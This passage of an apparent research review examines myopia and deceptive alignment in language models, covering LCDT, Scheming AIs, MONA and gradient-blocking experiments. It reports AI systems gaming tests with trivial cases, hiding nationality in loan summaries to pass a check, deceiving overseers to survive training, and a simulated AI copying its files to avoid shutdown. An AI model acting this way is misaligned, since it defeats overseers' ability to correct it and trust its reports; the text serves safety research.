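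Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. Cai and colleagues then added a few solutions written by a teacher model, for problems at the edge of what each model could solve, and pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. Despite the paper's title, some of this gain came from the teacher, which supplied solutions the models could hardly find on their own.

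Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) present a stronger challenge to Yue and colleagues in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small transformer to predict chains of rewriting steps, in which a letter expands into a short string or a string contracts into a letter. The steps were random, so the training text didn't show anyone pursuing a goal. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the network for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded that limit.

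Even with 1,024 attempts, the base network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the network can go straight from "bae" to "a". It learned such shortcuts reliably only if its original training text contained runs of several contractions. Text with about as many contractions, but where they less often followed one another, did not have this effect.

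They found something similar in Qwen3-4B, a language model they trained to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the problems that were too long for a step-by-step solution, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. It also applied one type of shortcut that its training had never required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

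So reinforcement learning can build procedures that the base model almost never produces, but only from suitable parts. Here, the models already knew the individual steps, and the problems were hard only because of the length limit. The experiment also isn't a case of training giving a new goal to a planner already in the base network. That network had learned from random steps, which did little to favor developing a planner.

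Yue and colleagues' results don't show retargeting either. Reinforcement learning might have directed a search already present in the base model toward correct answers. Or the base model might have learned to imitate both good and bad mathematicians, and reinforcement learning made it imitate the good ones more often. The results would look much the same in both cases, because pass@k depends only on whether answers are correct, not on how the model found them.

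### Planning before and after further training

A more direct approach is to look for plans in the same model before and after further training. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as part of a plan if it promoted a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and made the later token disappear.

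They ran this test on 60 simple programming problems that the tuned version could solve. It was planning on 13 of them and improvising on 11, and the remaining cases were unclear. The base version solved all 11 of the improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It could not have outscored the tuned version, because the researchers had selected problems that the tuned version solved. But if its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 problems, there would be only about a 1% chance of all six being planning problems. (The planning problems may just be harder, of course.)

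One of the problems was to calculate the $n$th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Before writing the first bracket, both versions had features that promoted the "2" in the formula. The base version also had features that promoted a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base version wrote the right one. In another problem, the tuned version planned to sort a list of digits, while the base version planned to use the function "max" and showed no sign of the better plan.

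Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it. In the tetrahedral example, tuning seems to have changed which of two plans the model follows. It may have done this by changing how the model scores plans, or only by weakening one faulty tendency. A couple of examples from such a small model can't show which explanation is right, and the comparison covers instruction tuning in general, not reinforcement learning in particular.

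Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might do more to encourage planning, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes, but they did not test this.

Even if they're right, more planning wouldn't necessarily make a planner easier to redirect. The mechanisms they found were task-specific, and reinforcement learning could add many more like them without connecting them to a single goal that someone could replace. No published study seems to trace the same planning mechanism in a language model before and after reinforcement learning.

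### What would settle the question for a base model

No experiment has yet demonstrated full retargeting, even in game-playing networks. Researchers have given a small maze network new destinations, with limited reliability, and made Sokoban networks take different routes to the same targets. In language models, they have changed planned words and rhymes, and shown that reinforcement learning can train a base model to use its existing abilities to earn a reward. None of these experiments found a planner in a base model and gave it a different goal.

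A decisive test could start with a transformer trained only to predict written records of walks through mazes. Each walker would be heading for an object, such as a key or a coin, that the record wouldn't identify. To predict the walk well, the network would have to infer the object and, ideally, work out the route. Researchers could look for the vectors that represent the inferred object and replace them with vectors from a different walk. This method, which Ma and Rui used on language models with up to 70 billion weights, doesn't require training a separate network to interpret the model.

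If the planner is retargetable, the network should then predict a sensible route to the new object at every later junction, even in unfamiliar mazes and when a wall blocks the obvious way. The researchers would also need to check that the network still represents each object in its true place, since otherwise they may have changed only where it represents the objects, and not which object it plans a route to. If some walkers take the shortest route and others avoid dangerous squares, the researchers could also try to swap that preference, to test whether they can change the criterion for choosing a route as well as the goal.

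The hardest version would make the goal an object that appears in the mazes but that no walker ever heads for. A network with a separate set of habits for each object that walkers do head for would probably fail, while a general planner should succeed. Success would not show whether the goal belonged to the network or to the walker it was simulating. If the new goal disappeared at the end of the record, it would belong to the simulated walker, but if it carried over into the next record, it would look more like a goal of the network.

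Researchers could also use the same network to test how easily further training redirects a planner. They could freeze all the weights except those that determine the goal, reward the network for reaching the new object, and count how many attempts it needs to learn this. They could then do the same with a network that predicts the walks equally well but shows no sign of planning. If the planning network learned far faster and could then reach the object in new mazes, next-token training would have produced a planner that could easily be redirected to a new goal. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment on a large base model, preferably one whose developers did not use multi-token prediction.

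## Myopia as a safety property

Even a very capable planner would be less dangerous if it didn't care about anything that happened after its current output. AI safety researchers call this indifference "myopia". A myopic AI would have no reason to acquire money or computers that would only be useful later, or to resist someone who was about to switch it off. It would also have no reason to behave well in training so that it could pursue some other goal after release, a strategy that researchers call "deceptive alignment".

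The proposal in this form dates from Evan Hubinger's essay *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) prefer myopia to a direct ban on deception because deception is hard to define exactly, and a deceiver cleverer than the people checking is even harder to catch. For example, an AI painter could probably find an obscure picture to copy more easily than anyone could find the original. But subtle deception usually takes foresight, so a ban on planning ahead would cover it, along with some harmless behaviour.

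*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) illustrates myopia with a simple game. An agent can press a button that gives it 1 point in the current round but takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent presses the button. An agent that refrains gives up a reward now to do better later, as a deceptively aligned AI does when it behaves well in training. Xu and Hubinger therefore want agents that reliably press the button, even though doing so lowers their total score.

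### Three kinds of myopia

People have used the word for several different properties. janus separates three of them in the 2023 essay on whether language models are myopic. (GPT-4 wrote most of the text from janus's ideas, and janus endorsed the result as technically correct.)

- Cognitive myopia means not representing or reasoning about the future at all.
- Value myopia means placing no value on anything after the current step. For a predictor, this means caring only about the accuracy of the next prediction.
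- Consequence-blindness means choosing outputs without regard to any effect the outputs themselves have.

Suppose a program is predicting a chess record, and White could play a knight fork. A cognitively myopic program can recognise a familiar pattern, but it never works out that the fork wins the queen. A value-myopic program can work this out if it helps to predict the fork, but it won't do extra work to prepare for its later predictions. A consequence-blind program may both work out what the fork wins and prepare for later predictions, but it won't raise the probability of the fork because the rest of the game would then be easier to predict, or because a player who reads the forecast might follow it.

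| Kind | What it would rule out | Cost in ability | Does next-token training reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | All plans that need foresight | Severe | No, because foresight can improve the next prediction |
| Value myopia | Giving up accuracy now for accuracy later | Small in small models, larger in bigger ones | No, because later penalties also train earlier computation |
| Consequence-blindness | Choosing an output for its effects | None in principle | Yes, if the model can't affect the training text |

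The cost of value myopia is the best measured of the three, thanks to Wu and colleagues' gradient-blocking experiments.

janus also cites research on how language models recall facts. When a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model starts to retrieve its location immediately, although the next word is almost certainly "is". This is weaker evidence than the gradient-blocking experiments, because the location could be a breadcrumb that helps with less likely next words, such as "in".

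Training improves accuracy over the whole text, so it doesn't reward value myopia. This is not evidence that language models care about the future, because a network can do work that helps predict later tokens without valuing anything.

Consequence-blindness matters most for safety, because seeking power and resisting shutdown are instrumental goals that make sense only if one's actions have effects. It would also prevent a model from deliberately making self-fulfilling prophecies. In theory, it need not limit a model's abilities, since a predictor could learn to reproduce any behaviour. But janus expects that pure imitation may not compete in practice with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results.

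### How a predictor can plan and still be consequence-blind

Caspar Oesterheld's small model, from the comments on janus's essay, makes it possible to check each part of a predictor for each kind of myopia. The model receives an input $x$ and has to predict two answers, $z_1$ and then $z_2$. A shared encoder $f$ processes the input, and two predictors, $g_1$ and $g_2$, use the result:

$$y=f(x),\qquad \hat z_1=g_1(y),\qquad \hat z_2=g_2(y,z_1)$$

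The second predictor receives the true first answer $z_1$, as in teacher forcing, and not the model's guess $\hat z_1$. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the losses on the two answers, training changes the weights of each part in these directions:

$$\Delta g_1\propto-\nabla_{g_1}\ell_1,\qquad \Delta g_2\propto-\nabla_{g_2}\ell_2,\qquad \Delta f\propto-\nabla_f(\ell_1+\ell_2)$$

The encoder has to serve both predictors. Suppose it has 10 units of computation, and using $a$ of them for the first answer and the rest for the second gives losses of $\ell_1=1/a$ and $\ell_2=4/(10-a)$. An even split gives a total loss of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The best split uses a third of the computation for the first answer, for a total of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. Training therefore trades some accuracy on the first answer for more on the second, so the encoder is not value-myopic. Oesterheld adds that this happens only because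 capacity is limited. An encoder with unlimited capacity could do everything either predictor needed.

The first predictor is different because $\ell_2$ doesn't appear in its update. Training doesn't push it to help the second predictor, let alone to choose a first answer that makes the second easier. But it can still plan ahead. Let $z_1$ be White's fork and $z_2$ the capture of the queen. If working out the capture is the best way to predict the fork, then training on $\ell_1$ alone will teach $g_1$ to do it. The resulting predictor plans ahead only to improve its present answer, without regard to how that answer affects the next one.

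The encoder is consequence-blind too, but only because $g_2$ receives the true answer. If $g_2$ instead received $\hat z_1$, and the gradient could flow back through it, the encoder could lower $\ell_2$ by making $g_1$ output something useful to $g_2$. Even then, if training updated $g_1$ only on $\ell_1$, those updates would counteract any change that made the first answer less accurate, since such a change would raise $\ell_1$.

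A transformer doesn't divide neatly into a separate part for each prediction, since it uses the same weights for all of them. The result about consequences still holds, because teacher forcing takes each input from the training data, so one output can't affect the next. But this result covers only the incentive, and Oesterheld notes that training could in principle still favour a model that understands its situation and is not myopic at all.

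### Changing the map and not the territory

A predictor may also influence the data it learns from. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski argues that training tends to ignore this influence even where it exists.

When a belief doesn't match the world, the mismatch would disappear if either of them changed, but people who want the truth change only the belief. Demski calls this partial agency, which means optimising through some channels of influence and ignoring others. An AI that leaves its off switch alone is another example, since disabling the switch might help it achieve its goal. Demski compares this to a standard idea from game theory, in which a player's strategy $a^*$ satisfies

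$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ u(a,a^*)$$

The first argument of $u$ is what the player does, and the second is what everyone else expects the player to do. The player chooses the best action while treating those expectations as fixed, even though they depend on the player's strategy. Similarly, the bank-run forecaster of Oesterheld and colleagues can settle on an accurate forecast if it treats the public's reaction as fixed, but it overstates the danger if it also optimises through the forecast's effect on that reaction.

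Demski's essays from that October include a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, whose title has become shorthand for this danger. For instance, when Shimi and Hubinger's readers discussed simulators, they used "predict-o-matic" to mean a predictor that chooses its outputs to make later events easier to predict.

Ordinary supervised training should not favor a network that sacrifices accuracy on one answer to make a later one easier. Suppose a network answers two questions in turn, and its first answer can affect what the correct second answer will be. Answering the first question slightly worse could raise its loss there by 0.1 but make the second question trivial, lowering its loss there by 2.0 and the total by 1.9. But ordinary supervised training treats the questions separately. The lower loss on the second question strengthens whatever parts of the network gave the easy answer, while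 the parts that made it easy receive only the penalty of 0.1. Demski compares the parts that benefit to parasites, since they gain from the manipulation without receiving the penalty. Over time, parts that answer the first question without this manipulation should prevail. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly gives earlier actions credit for later rewards.

The argument assumes that one part of the network manipulates and a different part benefits. If a single planner handles both questions, the saving strengthens the whole planner. Demski acknowledges this, describes the essay as rough intuitions, and asks whether anyone can formalise the argument. In the comments, Hubinger worries that full agents may be simpler than partial ones, in which case many kinds of training would favour them.

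Wei Dai raised a different problem in the same comments. A model with the goal of a low recorded loss on its current answer could output a string that exploits a software flaw, take over the computer and overwrite the record, even if it had no goals concerning later questions. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because the model would have to represent the computer it runs on in great detail before it could have such a goal, and training should find simpler goals first. Still, the example shows that a model with no goals for later steps could have goals about the consequences of its output.

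### Cooperation between separate moments

An agent that values only the current step may still act as though it cared about later ones. In the button game, an agent that presses in every round earns 1 point and loses 10 each time, for a net of −9 per round, while one that never presses gets 0. The agent in each round can't change the previous round. But it knows that the earlier agent reasoned in the same way, so it may conclude that if it refrains, the earlier agent probably refrained too. Xu and Hubinger point out that this reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, could lead an agent to refrain without valuing the future.

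Uncertainty about the present can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button earns 1 point but takes 10 points from the agent in every round after the thousandth. If the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that it is already past that point, the expected gain from pressing is

$$1-10q$$

It will refrain if $q$ is more than 0.1, purely for its own immediate benefit. An AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave well for the same reason.

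Xu and Hubinger also give an example with two selfish players who can cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. Selfish players defect in this game. But if there is an even chance that the game swaps their choices, each player expects 0.5 points when only one defects, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

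The strangest case has two buttons. STOP ends the game and earns the agent 1 point. DEFERENCE loses the agent 1 point but gives 10 to the agent in the previous round. An agent might press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing, even though an agent that already exists seems to have no reason to. The previous agent might have simulated this one to decide whether to let it exist, and this agent can't be sure that it isn't in that simulation.

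Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, one that would make agents refuse all such deals and never doubt where they are. One commenter worried that safety might depend on keeping powerful AIs stupid in selected ways. A second commenter thought that standard reinforcement learning already teaches reward-seeking agents to refuse most of these deals, if training includes similar situations, but still worried about agents that might be swayed by the idea that they are in a simulation.

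These cases apply only weakly to a base model, because they all start with an agent that wants something and reasons about its own position, and next-token training doesn't give a network a reward that it could want. But if a network did have goals of its own, value myopia would not be enough to make it safe.

Another objection is that, even without unusual reasoning, a perfectly myopic agent could have the goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger note that for any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. They don't expect such contrived goals to matter much in practice.

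### Who does the looking ahead?

Myopia can also be a property of the training method. In myopic reinforcement learning, a supervisor scores each action immediately, and the agent never gets credit for what happens later. The supervisor therefore has to judge where each action will lead, which is a serious handicap. The developers of AlphaGo only needed to recognise a won game, and would have found it far harder to score every move correctly in advance.

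It is also unclear how much safety this buys. Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows. For any such approval scores, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same actions best for an agent that plans ahead:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's value. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, an action has an approval of 6, and the best action after it has an approval of 7. The reward is then 6 − 7 = −1, and an agent that looks ahead values the action at −1 + 7 = 6, the same as its approval. In both kinds of training, an agent that can work out where its actions lead has an advantage, so myopic training may produce an agent that thinks just as far ahead as any other.

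The best reply is that a small error in a long-term reward can make a disastrous plan the highest-scoring one, while an error in approval usually affects only one action. In a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game, the agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person approving each move would soon have stopped approving. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviews Lindner about a more recent method based on the same idea, which trains each action only on a person's sense of whether it is generally good. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps to get a high score without doing what people wanted.

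The reply is weaker if the agent can influence the supervisor. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, about an AI that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may come to like it, but one who doesn't can't judge the novel's effects and may have to reject every plan whose benefits are not immediate and easy to explain.

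Next-token training avoids part of this problem because the people who wrote the text have already planned ahead. The fork is in the chess record because White foresaw the capture, so no supervisor has to work out how good the move is. But a network that predicts a planner well may have to reproduce the planning, and then it matters what keeps that planning from serving anything other than prediction.

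### A decision rule that ignores its effect on others

Shimi and Hubinger tried to define an agent that can model planners without trying to influence them. Their proposal, Lonely CDT (LCDT), modifies causal decision theory (CDT), in which an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Before choosing, an LCDT agent removes from its model of the situation any influence its choice has on other agents' decisions or on its own later decisions.

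Suppose an AI takes an action $a$, a person responds with a decision $h$, and $U$ measures how much the AI likes the result. CDT chooses the $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\,U(a,h)$$

LCDT replaces the person's actual response with an average that stays the same whatever the AI does:

$$\sum_h \bar P(h)\,U(a,h),\qquad \bar P(h)=\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,P(h\mid a')$$

Here $\pi(a')$ is a fixed estimate of how likely the AI is to take each action. Suppose a supervisor approves a flattering lie 90% of the time and an honest report 20% of the time. The AI gains 10 points for approval and loses 1 for inventing the lie. Under CDT, the lie is worth 8 points and the honest report 2. If $\pi$ gives each action a probability of one half, an AI using LCDT assumes a 55% chance of approval either way. The lie is then worth 4.5 points and the honest report 5.5, so the AI tells the truth.

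One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems resembles prediction. An agent tries to match a person's choice between two options over many rounds. If the agent is wrong in every round before the last, the person will copy its final choice. Otherwise, the person's final choice is random. Suppose the first nine rounds are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 100. Matching the person as well as possible earns an average of 9 + 50 = 59 points, while being wrong in the first nine rounds earns 100. A CDT agent therefore answers wrongly on purpose to make the person predictable. An LCDT agent assumes it can't affect the person's last choice, so it tries to match the person in every round.

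In another test, the agent can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Defecting (acting on its bad motives) earns 1 point in training and 4 in use, and ends the game. Cooperating lets the game continue, but an agent that always cooperates earns nothing. With one decision in training followed by one in use, an agent that must defect with the same probability each time does best at 5/8, averaging 1.56 points. Always defecting earns 1. LCDT always defects, because it ignores how the overseer will respond. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers would see the bad motive in training and could correct it.

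The cost in ability is very large. An LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking makes no difference. If its reward comes from a person, it is indifferent between all its actions. LCDT also has more basic problems, some of which Shimi and Hubinger pointed out themselves and some of which commenters found:

- The rule works only if the agent's model of the world labels people as agents. An AI that modelled a person as a collection of cells might see nothing wrong with manipulating the cells.
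- LCDT removes influence on decisions but not on their results. Joe Collman imagined an AI that secretly swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that a person freely chooses one and gets the other.
- The agent can still make long-term plans that don't pass through anyone's decisions. It might start building a factory if it expects to continue the work later.
- Its beliefs can become inconsistent. In another of Collman's examples, an AI burns a kite that someone is flying. It knows that the kite is gone but still predicts that the person will probably steer it left or right.

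Hubinger accepted the inconsistency but said the purpose of LCDT is to produce an agent that never deceives, so that it does harm after release only if it also does harm in training. Collman answered that because the agent ignores its effects on people, it would still accept any amount of harm to them for a tiny gain elsewhere, and that this would make it hard to train into anything useful.

Shimi and Hubinger's main reply was that such an agent doesn't need to influence anyone if its job is to simulate people. They had in mind a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The LCDT agent would output only what that group would decide. But Collman pointed out that an efficient simulation might contain parts that count as agents. The LCDT agent would then ignore its influence on those parts and might run the simulation badly. Hubinger agreed that this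 was a real concern.

Next-token training similarly rewards a model for treating other people's decisions as fixed, but it doesn't require labeling any agents. The model is correct to treat those decisions as fixed, because the writers of the training text can't react to its outputs. An LCDT agent, by contrast, has to ignore influence that it knows it has. A language model also has real influence when it talks to a user, but training on fixed text didn't teach it to use that influence or to ignore it.

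### Harmless predictor, dangerous character

One reader of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* objected that a system imitating a far-sighted person must think about long-term consequences, so it is odd to call it myopic. The reply in the comments was that the simulator thinks about the person's goals only to work out what the person would do next. It doesn't choose its answer to achieve those goals or to make the person easier to predict later.

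If the distinction held, it would make testing for deception easier. A simulator of this kind would output a deceptive statement only when the simulated character would make one. Researchers could switch characters, compare them and look for deception, and the simulator would have no reason to interfere. A deceptive agent pretending to be a simulator, however, might tamper with the tests.

A predictor's text can be dangerous even if the predictor has no interest in its effects. Suppose a base model continues the log of a fictional AI that has just learned that its operators plan to shut it down. The most likely next line might be a command that copies the AI's files to another computer. A model that ignores the consequences of its output would still give that command a high probability because it fits the story. If someone has connected the model's output to a real computer, the command will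 run and copy the files, just as it would if the model wanted to survive.

For this reason, janus treats aligning the simulator and aligning its characters as separate problems. Even if a simulator only predicts, its users still have to get reliably safe characters from it. Hubinger and several colleagues took up this task in their 2023 series *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which includes an essay on achieving alignment by carefully choosing what the model conditions on. Success would depend on the text people give the model as well as on its training.

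## Whether a training objective can guarantee myopia

Choosing a model's characters carefully is enough only if the network behind them does nothing but predict. Next-token training on human text rewards only prediction, but janus warns that a myopic training objective doesn't guarantee a myopic model. Training adjusts a network according to its predictions, and networks with very different aims can make the same predictions.

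### Different aims, same predictions

Suppose that 60% of chess players at White's level would choose the knight fork, and that three networks all give it a probability of 0.6. The first works out what such players tend to do and reports the result. The second has the goal of a low loss, and gives an honest forecast because that has the lowest expected loss. The third has the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts well to avoid being changed by training, and waits, which makes it deceptively aligned. If the three networks give the same probabilities on every training text, their losses are identical.

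In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and several co-authors list nine ways a language model might work inside. They drop four, including a loose collection of heuristics, because they don't expect these to reach human-level ability. The other five are:

- a predictor with a fixed idea of where its data come from,
- a predictor that considers every possible source of its data,
- an agent that wants a low loss on the present text,
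- an agent that wants accurate predictions over the long run, and might make some bad ones to get easier text later, and
- a deceptive agent that wants power for some other purpose.

They argue that an agent with an unrelated goal could survive training only by deception. If it pursued its goal openly, its predictions would get worse and training would change it.

### The case for a plain predictor

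Hubinger and his co-authors still think that deception is less likely in a base model than in most other systems, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A capable network needs a detailed model of the world whatever its goal, so simplicity here depends on how much information the goal adds to that model. "Satisfy human preferences" adds a lot. A deceptive network could have a much shorter goal and infer from its model of the world what the developers hope to see. "Predict the next token" is already about as short as a goal can be, so a deceptive network's goal would be little or no shorter.

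To see how much depends on this, suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training finds it. If the intended goal takes $K_1$ bits and an unrelated one takes $K_2$, training favours the unrelated goal by a factor of

$$2^{K_1-K_2}$$

If the intended goal and an unrelated goal each take 50 bits to specify, they are equally likely. If the intended goal takes 60 bits and the unrelated one still takes 50, the unrelated one is 1,024 times as likely. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities in a real network, and a small error in the estimate could reverse the conclusion. There may also be many short unrelated goals, in which case they would be more likely as a group even if each were only as likely as the intended goal.

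The prediction goal may also take longer to describe than it seems. An honest predictor trained on websites from 2015 to 2022 needs a rule for what to predict when a prompt contains a page from 2030. A deceptive network doesn't need this rule, because it can choose whatever prediction would gain it the most power, but it does have to store its own objective, such as a count of paperclips. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests collecting the training data as simply as possible, to keep the honest predictor's rule short.

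There are two further reasons to expect the plain predictor, at least early in training. A network can't deceive its developers unless it understands its own situation, and this understanding does little to improve predictions of most text, though it eventually helps with some, such as papers about language models. The network would also need to care about the future, which next-token training doesn't directly reward. However, predicting people who do care about the future probably requires planning machinery, which gradient descent might easily repurpose.

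### Goals that reach past the training signal

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains more generally how a model can end up with goals its training never rewarded. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. A model that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes does well, and a model that wants as many as possible over all time may do well too. The gradients don't depend on anything that happens after the ten minutes, so they can't directly push the model to ignore what happens then. Similarly, some people care about what will happen in a trillion years, even though evolution has been running for only a few billion.

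Carlsmith calls the period over which training does exert this pressure the "incentivized episode". It may differ from the unit that developers call an episode. For example, someone who treated each next-token prediction as an episode might conclude that training never rewards a language model for thinking further ahead, but pre-caching shows that it sometimes does.

Goals may also lack time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may have the goal that someone solves it, even after the five minutes are up. Training corrects this goal if it leads the model to spend its time on a letter urging future mathematicians to work on the problem, because the letter gets a low score. But if the model just solves the problem, training does little to change the goal.

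Next-token training on fixed text doesn't reward a network for having goals about the effects of its outputs, and it penalizes such goals only if they make the predictions less accurate. The main pressure against them is the computation they use up. Carlsmith counts this wasted effort as a reason for optimism, but notes that training may leave enough slack for such a goal to survive.

Developers can push a model further toward myopia by offering it trades, such as fewer coins now for more later, and training it to refuse. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with long-term goals may refuse the trades so that training doesn't change those goals.

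### Blocking gradients in larger models

Developers can also try to build myopia into the network. janus describes informal experiments at Conjecture with gradient-blocked training, in which the loss on later tokens can't train the computation done at earlier ones. The researchers trained four ordinary transformers and four with the block, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. They used the same data for all eight but tuned the training settings separately for each design, which makes it less likely that the blocked models did worse only because the settings suited the ordinary ones.

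The block reduced performance very little at 117 million weights, but more in larger models. Conjecture published no figures, and janus warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence, but the results agree with the trend Wu and colleagues measured.

This kind of training makes a network closer to value-myopic, because the network no longer gives up accuracy at one position for accuracy at another. But we can infer very little about the network's goals from this. A network with the block can still plan ahead to improve its present prediction. The training could also leave the network with the paperclip goal unchanged, provided that network plans afresh at each position or happens to leave useful results for later ones.

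Blocking the attention gradients doesn't make the network more consequence-blind either. If developers later reward the model for whole answers, the reward applies directly to the choice of each token, so it can reinforce an early token for what it led to even with every attention gradient blocked.

### Rewarding each step by approval

The method that Lindner discussed with Filan tries to make reinforcement learning itself myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose actions for their immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action

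$$a_i=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. Its first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and its second on how many of them the program passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1 point at the first step, and the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. The total is 1.6 points with thorough tests and 2 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the first reward, which is the same for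 both kinds, so it favours neither.

Ordinary training produced trivial tests, including sets in which every answer was the same. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on high-quality tests neither model had seen. Both models had received the same rewards for each step.

In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

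With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

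The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy would make the profitable decision.

MONA also has limits that better approval would not remove. A model can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It can also gain approval by misleading the overseer. And it is unlikely to learn effective strategies that the overseer can't follow, such as the AlphaGo move that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because it may reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

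They also say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat. A model might still cheat because of a character it acquired in some other way. Next-token training has the same gap between what it rewards and what it guarantees.

### When the overseer is imperfect

Farquhar and colleagues' third test was a small grid world where an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent can score twice by first pushing another box in front of the camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used this test to study approval from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to the cheat, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

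| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With learned approval, the agent never cheated but usually failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. This run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might make the agent competent, or might bring the cheating back.

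### When the text depends on the model

The argument that next-token training is consequence-blind assumes that a model's outputs can't affect the text it learns from. This assumption fails when a model's outputs become training data for the same model or its successors. Much new text now comes from language models, but that alone doesn't violate the assumption, because text written by an older model is as fixed as text written by a person.

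Suppose a model writes texts that begin with A or B, and developers train each new version only on what the last one wrote. If version $t$ begins with A with probability $p_t$, and the program that samples from it favours likely tokens by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, then

$$p_{t+1}=\frac{p_t^2}{p_t^2+(1-p_t)^2}$$

The probability of A rises from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9%. The text becomes much easier to predict, but no version of the model produced A for that reason. Each version only predicted its training data accurately. A series of models can therefore produce increasingly predictable text without any of them selecting text for its predictability.

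Steering could arise if something selects output for being predictable. Developers would do this if they ran many such series and kept the one with the lowest loss on its own text.

If a model works out that it is predicting itself, many different predictions would be accurate, because it will write whatever it predicts. It therefore can't use accuracy to choose among them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this problem for a training method in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Early versions of the model might try to predict where the process will end, and their predictions could then determine the outcome. If they favored outcomes that make the world more predictable, the result could be very unsafe.

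Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but janus notes that a model trained only on human writing may still recognise its own output when it generates text. They could also add more text about how AI models should behave, though a model might conclude that it differs from the ones described. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of a feedback loop that made several AI models fixate on creatures such as goblins.

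### When the training algorithm rewards steering

Whether training teaches a model to steer depends on the algorithm as well as the objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would teach that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden".

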